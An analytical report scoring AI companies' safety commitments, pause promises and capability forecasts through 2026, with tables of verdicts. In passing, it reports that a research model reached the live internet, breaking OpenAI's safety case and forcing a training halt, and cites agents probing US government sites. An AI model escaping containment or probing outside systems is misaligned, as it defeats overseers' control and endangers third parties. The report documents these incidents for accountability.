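In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers, protecting the weights, and reporting on capabilities and safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not in leaks or press reports.

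The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A zero is more suspicious when a company that had kept its promise would have told the public. On protecting model weights, where secrecy is often sensible, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, eight companies scored zero and the average was 34%. The zeros for rewards are more worrying, because a reward can't encourage outsiders to report flaws if they don't know about it.

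(The paper also gives the average for weight security as 22.9%, but the individual scores support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and two others must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.)

Some of the high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that produce neither got full marks. The eight that produce either averaged 84%. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

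The commitments were often too vague to score reliably. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on only 76% before discussing the rest. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have had the same practices before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it and explain what they did differently.

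### Later scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a newer scorecard called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not the companies promised to adopt them, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and none got better than a C+.

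That same month, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They rate the quality of the promises, so a company could keep a weak promise perfectly and still score badly. Individual promises with a date or a definite condition are a better test of whether a developer keeps its word.

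### Seoul, xAI and Google

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already suggested in 2023 that developers be prepared to pause.

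The promise to publish a framework was easy for the leading developers to keep, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released theirs in 2023 and Google released one a few days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI's (2025) progress report before the Paris summit cited the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise. The promise required more of companies that had no framework, such as Meta, Amazon and xAI.

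xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It published the final version on 20 August 2025, 102 days after that deadline. In the meantime it had released Grok 4, then its most capable model. A draft arguably met the Seoul deadline, but xAI clearly missed the one it had set for itself. It is hard to think of a good excuse, since xAI had chosen the date and only had to finish a document.

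Google's case is less clear because its White House commitment to publish reports on all significant new models set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later, followed by a longer report. Google had called the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. Google eventually did what it had promised, but a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for three weeks. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. The delay did not affect Google's 77% in the White House scorecard, which only covered the period up to the end of 2024.

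### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. The words "to date" made this a much smaller promise than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which is how many people remember it. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, it would be 27 times as large by the fourth year, and a fifth of the original capacity would be less than 1% of the total.

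The team apparently did not receive even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded, since it runs until July 2027 and did not specify which staff would do the work. OpenAI's capacity has grown so much that it may already have used more than a fifth of its 2023 computing power on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. In August 2026 it said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI has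 never published an account of the 20%, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept the promise. A pledge of a share of resources is of little use to outsiders unless the developer also promises to publish the figures.

### Anthropic's undertaking to pause

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It also promised stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic kept the second promise in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. But eight days earlier, it had made that promise easier to keep by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

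Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but "dialed back that language". The new framework separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

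Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

The argument about competitors is the weaker one, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and it would hardly have been needed if everyone else were going to stop too. The argument about testing is stronger, because Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how hard the tests would be to interpret, and a rule based on a threshold is difficult to follow when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But that problem could also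 have been a reason for more caution, such as pausing whenever the test results were unclear.

Chris Painter of METR, which had helped develop the idea of such frameworks, welcomed the promised reports. But he worried that without a fixed point at which a developer must stop, danger might increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This concern became more concrete in April, when Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was below the threshold for automated research.

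### OpenAI's pauses

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and links the pause to both that promise and the Hugging Face break-in.

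The dates suggest that the break-in was the main cause of the two-week pause. Kahn places the pause in late July, but OpenAI did not conclude until the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI also described the pause as following the break-in. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will stop work after an accident than that it will stop when a test result crosses a threshold.

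OpenAI's response to the test result itself was narrower. On 7 August, it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra was continuing under the stricter rules, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was indeed Critical.

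Whether OpenAI kept this promise depends on how one reads it. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, though most people would take "halt further development" to mean that all work on the model stops. OpenAI listed its new controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, so under the framework's wording a halt could end almost as soon as it began. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they do. OpenAI seems to have taken the promise seriously without doing what its plainest reading suggests.

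OpenAI's pause in September went further. After a research model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that model's training run, and then all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It had based its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its defences and making further attempts to break through them.

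OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. In October it described the breakout attempts it had promised, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, a bigger change than the fix it had promised. By its own account, OpenAI met its conditions, but no outsider has confirmed this.

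These pauses were probably expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time to fall behind a competitor. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause. Another break-in could also have done OpenAI more harm than losing a few weeks of training. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept real delays when its defences have visibly failed, but it would have had strong practical reasons to pause even without a promise.

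Anthropic did not pause in August. It said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published, and that its commitment to safety had not changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but argued that what matters is whether developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of any delay. By that test, Anthropic could have been right to continue, but each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

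OpenAI has said it will stop again if necessary. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" as new problems emerge.

| Promise | Developer | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | xAI, May 2024 | draft on the opening day | partly borne out |
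| Revise the draft within three months | xAI, February 2025 | 102 days late | contradicted |
| Report on significant new models | Google, July 2023 | first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release | partly borne out |
| Give 20% of 2023 computing power to alignment | OpenAI, July 2023 | team reportedly never got it; no figures published | contradicted for the original team, otherwise unresolved |
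| Apply stricter protections when a model may need them | Anthropic, 2023 | applied to Claude Opus 4, after narrowing the security standard | borne out |
| Pause if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic, September 2023 | rewritten in February 2026 | unresolved |
| Halt development of a Critical model | OpenAI, April 2025 | some work on Astra paused | partly borne out |
| Resume only after a fix and further testing | OpenAI, September 2026 | training resumed without internet access | borne out, by OpenAI's account |

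### Is rewriting a promise the same as breaking it?

Anthropic's promise to pause is "unresolved" because the company never announced that the condition for a pause had been met. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three safety frameworks and found that all set conditions for halting development and allowed for later updates. Developers need some freedom to revise rules they wrote before anyone understood the risks well.

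People rely on a conditional promise before its condition is met. An employee may join a company, or a legislator may decide that a law can wait, because the company has said it will stop at a certain point. If the company withdraws the promise as that point approaches, they lose what they relied on, even though the company has not technically broken the promise.

Ignoring rewritten promises also makes developers look more reliable than they are. Suppose a company makes ten promises to pause, and the conditions for all ten eventually arise. It rewrites four beforehand and keeps five of the other six. It has kept 83% of the promises that remained, but someone who relied on the original ten would have got a pause only half the time. The gap will be widest for the promises that are most burdensome to keep, because a company has the most reason to rewrite those.

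Some revisions deserve less suspicion than others. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, saying it did not fit new criteria, and moved it to other policies. That loosened the framework, but OpenAI explained the change in the document itself. The same framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than that developer and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is fairer than removing a promise later because competitors exist, since anyone relying on the framework could see in advance how competition might weaken it.

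A revision can also make a promise stricter. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it when it declared Astra Critical. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", which commits it to very little, but by November it said it had introduced them.

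New laws in California and the European Union limit developers' freedom to treat their frameworks as voluntary. But OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and OpenAI can still rewrite those practices. The most important promise to check for in the new version will be the one to halt development of a Critical model, now that OpenAI knows what it loses by halting.

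## Claims about what models can do, and forecasts of what they will do

Outsiders can check a claim about a model's abilities by trying the model, so false claims seldom last long. Independent checks have shown that OpenAI and Meta exaggerated what their models could do. But models have improved so quickly that by 2026 they could do some of what a developer had wrongly claimed in 2025. Yann LeCun underrated language models while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early, though since early 2025 independent forecasters have often been further off by predicting them too late.

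### GPT-4's bar exam score

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for new American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found no source for that figure in OpenAI's technical report, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The best match is a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's 298, was at the 90th percentile.

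Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, which makes them an easy group to beat. The middle score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three stronger groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
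| People who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two groups, Martínez used official averages and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. For example, first-time test takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 scored 158, which would beat about 79% of them. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in how the graders marked the essays, so GPT-4's essay scores, its weakest results, are also the least certain.

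The researchers who originally gave GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* OpenAI's wording is partly defensible, because people who sit the exam in February are test takers too. But its technical report also called its percentiles "conservative", meaning at the lower end of the likely range, which is hard to defend if OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the weakest available group. Nobody disputes the more basic claim that GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and its score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses the exam.

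### Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

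In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025), a score that put Meta in second place. The downloadable model was a different version. Within days LMArena's organisers stated that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised its entry to please human voters (also quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when the organisers tested it.

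The downloadable model performed respectably. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, based on a range of tests. According to Shapiro, Meta denied cheating and described its entry as normal experimentation. The claim in Meta's launch announcement was also literally true, because the announcement called the version experimental. But most readers would assume that the scores in a launch announcement belong to the product.

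LeCun later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). An insider's admission is normally strong evidence, but this one is weaker because LeCun was leaving to start his own company after falling out with Meta, and had said that he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. The leaderboard results are convincing without his testimony.

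Meta may also have benefited from choosing its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site in one month before the launch. The site let some developers withdraw scores they didn't like. Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good, and that chance typically moved each measured rating up or down by 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that published only that score would mislead readers about how good its model was, even though the measurement was real.

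An extra 20 points would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 53%, so luck probably explains less of the gap between second and 32nd place than the customisation does. Singh and colleagues trained a model without any data from the site, and it won 23.5% of contests on a related test. When such data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard, but their proposal to publish every score would apply to Cohere too.

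### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades".

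Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's retelling was false. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reports that the OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. It also says GPT-5's search was still useful, since relevant papers can be hard to find when mathematicians in different fields use different terms.

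Less than three months later, models were solving open Erdős problems. On 4 January 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, confirmed the first solution that an AI had found on its own, according to The Decoder. That spring, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model solved it, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

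In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August. By then, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, the collection that had embarrassed Weil.

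On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, of which about 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Unlike Weil's post, the release came with papers that mathematicians could check, and a computer had verified complete proofs for 42% of the results.

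Weil's claim is still contradicted, because GPT-5 had not done what he said it had. But language models could do original mathematics by January. A false claim shows that the speaker was careless or dishonest, but it is very little evidence about what the technology will be able to do a few months later.

True claims of success can also mislead if readers don't know how often the model failed. A database of attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 put the success rate at only 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on the same 68 open problems, which Bloom had picked for their difficulty and interest. Each system worked without human help and had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

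OpenAI's October results included 372 successes on about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9%. The same technology can therefore look extremely capable in a list of 372 successes and quite limited in a test on 68 hard problems. Because the problems, budgets and standards for success were all different, the results don't show that OpenAI's internal model was three times as good as Astra.

### What LeCun thought language models could never learn

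In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He believed that no text explains this. By 2023 GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact only if someone has written it down. But people often write about dropped plates, spilled drinks and moved furniture, and a model can infer general rules from many such descriptions.

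Harder tests of everyday reasoning show the same progress. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions, about objects, time and people, that most adults can answer. Epoch AI lists a score of 28% for Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and 95% for the best model. These results are less direct evidence against LeCun's argument about text, because developers now train many models on images as well.

LeCun gave a more general argument in talks in 2023. Language models write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

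P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token answer would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being right. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in OpenAI's October release took between one and 20 million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, a model would have to make fewer than one fatal error per 1.4 million tokens to have even a 50% chance of success after a million tokens. It is much more likely that models can notice a mistake, go back and try something else, and that the formula is wrong to assume they can't recover. LeCun could reply that training models to reason and check their work was the redesign he had in mind, but they still write one token at a time, which is the feature he blamed.

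LeCun also calls language models a "dead end" on the road to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That claim is unresolved, and his failed examples are only weak evidence against it. His record is unusual because he has both underestimated and overestimated language models. Ten months after the interview with Fridman, he told people that Galactica, a model his company Meta was launching, would write papers with relevant references, but it could not do so reliably.

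### Suleyman's forecast about invented answers

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot developer Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft, predicted in June 2023 that language models' hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Figures from the autumn of 2026, more than a year after that deadline, show that they had not been.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed anyway:

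hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false. Suppose that one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 100, or 59 questions. A second model answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the other 600, or 66 questions. The first model has a much higher hallucination rate but gives slightly fewer wrong answers. A model could also get a rate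 of zero by declining every question, which would make it useless.

The test also uses questions that are hard for models, so people asking about ordinary subjects will see fewer made-up answers than these rates suggest. But Suleyman predicted that the problem would largely disappear, and some of the best models still guess about half the time when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, propose that this happens because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess. Google's figures suggest that a developer can greatly reduce guessing, but that newer models won't necessarily guess less. Carbon came out after Argon and scored higher overall, yet it guessed nearly three times as often.

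### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He did not specify whose code he meant. The deadline for the first forecast was 10 September 2025 at the latest, and whether it came true depends on what one counts.

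| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All the code in the world | about half at Google in February 2026 | contradicted |
| All the code at Anthropic | 70–90% in January 2026, by the company's estimate | partly borne out |
| Code on some teams at Anthropic | Amodei's statement in October 2025 | borne out, by Anthropic's account |

The first reading is the most natural. Five months after the deadline, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that AI agents were writing about half of its code. If a leading AI developer had reached only about half, the rest of the world cannot have reached 90%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

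In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this held for all the code that Anthropic's engineers were adding to its products. His doubt seems to have been right, because in January 2026 the company gave Fortune a company-wide range of 70–90%. Anthropic may have reached the predicted level that winter, several months late. If the prediction had been about Anthropic, that timing would still have made it a fairly good forecast of a large change.

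The share of code AI writes also differs from the share of programmers' work it does. Amodei acknowledged this at the time, saying people would still have to specify what the software should do. Many who repeated the 90% figure as a prediction about programmers' jobs left out this qualification.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely at these goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal on time.

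OpenAI set this goal, decided what would count as an intern and judged the result itself. It later published figures that let readers judge for themselves. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that delivers models to users.

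Whether that amounts to an intern is partly subjective. A human intern who failed at more than half of such tasks might still be useful and would probably learn from the failures, but few managers would call the work automated research. The goal is best treated as one that OpenAI reports having met. The 2028 target will be easier to judge if OpenAI specifies beforehand which tasks an automated researcher must complete and how often.

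| Claim | Speaker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores around the top 10% on the bar exam | OpenAI, March 2023 | partly borne out |
| Llama 4 Maverick's chat version scores 1417 | Meta, April 2025 | partly borne out |
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | Weil, OpenAI, October 2025 | contradicted |
| Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | contradicted |
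| Language models are a dead end for superintelligence | LeCun, leaving Meta | unresolved |
| Hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025 | Suleyman, Inflection AI, June 2023 | contradicted |
| AI will write 90% of code within six months | Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | contradicted for all code, partly borne out for Anthropic's |
| An automated research intern by September 2026 | Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | borne out, by OpenAI's account |

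### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

These forecasts are a poor sample because they are famous. The broadest recent comparison, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, set forecasts by several groups beside what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. He concluded that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and AI experts too pessimistic. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress the most, he found.

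Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that regularly answers questions about the future of AI. It includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers too. He also used a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress.

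| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
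| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

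Todd had been more optimistic than most panellists about both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error was in mathematics, where the researchers' median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each) was nearly 30 years too late. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

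Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Todd predicted that the leading companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Overall, events moved at 70–90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, although it underestimated revenue.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise by a steady number of points. In the early stages of a test, scores tend to multiply instead, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

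### How far Todd's ranking can be trusted

Todd's evidence that most people underestimated AI is much stronger than his evidence for the order of the groups. The panellists answered fixed questions with numbers and dates, whereas company leaders mostly forecast in interviews and speeches. There they choose the subject and can leave the terms vague, as Amodei did. To compare the two groups, someone has to decide which of the leaders' remarks count and what they meant.

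Todd is also generous to company leaders. He writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by assuming that their six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months. But a six-month prediction that comes true after 18 months took three times as long as the speaker said. That may be a small error compared with the researchers' 30 years, but it would matter a great deal to a company that had hired or fired people because of the prediction. Todd's rule fits Amodei's forecast about code if he meant Anthropic's code, but it doesn't fit Suleyman's forecast, which was made before the period Todd studied.

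The questions also overlap. The mathematics and programming tests and the measure of task length all depend on the same improvements in reasoning, so a forecaster who misjudged those improvements would get several answers wrong at once. Seven such questions may provide little more information than two or three independent ones. Todd's personal record is too short to show much either. Three of his five scored forecasts fell within his stated ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

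A more basic problem is that the comparison covers a period when progress sped up, which favors people who always predict rapid progress. In early 2025 it was uncertain whether the faster trend would last, and a forecast halfway between two possibilities can be sensible even if one of them then comes true. If progress had slowed, superforecasters might have ranked first and company leaders last with the same reasoning.

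### Other scorings

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people had predicted test scores for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on software repairs and computer use. For computer use, they expected 60% and the best system scored 72.6%. They were far off only on a test of hacking, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

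Todd, answering in August 2025 or later, expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026. People in the earlier survey had correctly predicted a higher score by the end of 2025. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong, at least for people interested enough in AI progress to fill in such a survey.

One of those forecasters, writing in Planned Obsolescence, overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Todd underestimated test scores and overestimated revenue. Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the contrast suggests that whether someone "overestimates AI" can depend on which questions they answer and when.

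The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reviewed an earlier tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on short-term questions, and the small differences could have been due to chance. Members of the public did much worse than both. The tournament covered existential risks in general, so this result doesn't contradict Todd's claim that experts did better on AI, but it suggests that superforecasters' poor results on AI come from something particular to that subject. They may assume that dramatic change is rare, a rule that works well in geopolitics.

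Both groups have underestimated AI before. In a 2021 contest, forecasters expected the best model to score 57% on a broad knowledge test by June 2022, and it scored 68%, according to Planned Obsolescence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the institute's September 2025 paper found experts and superforecasters had been too pessimistic about AI's performance on three well-known tests. These earlier errors make it less likely that Todd's result reflects only one unusual period. Individual forecasts also vary widely around the averages. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

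AI Forecast Ledger gives company leaders a far worse record than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 forecasts on its list and counted one success, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Heads of AI companies made three of the four failed forecasts. Amodei made the one about code, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger's anonymous compilers pick the "loudest" predictions, which may be more likely than others to be exaggerated.

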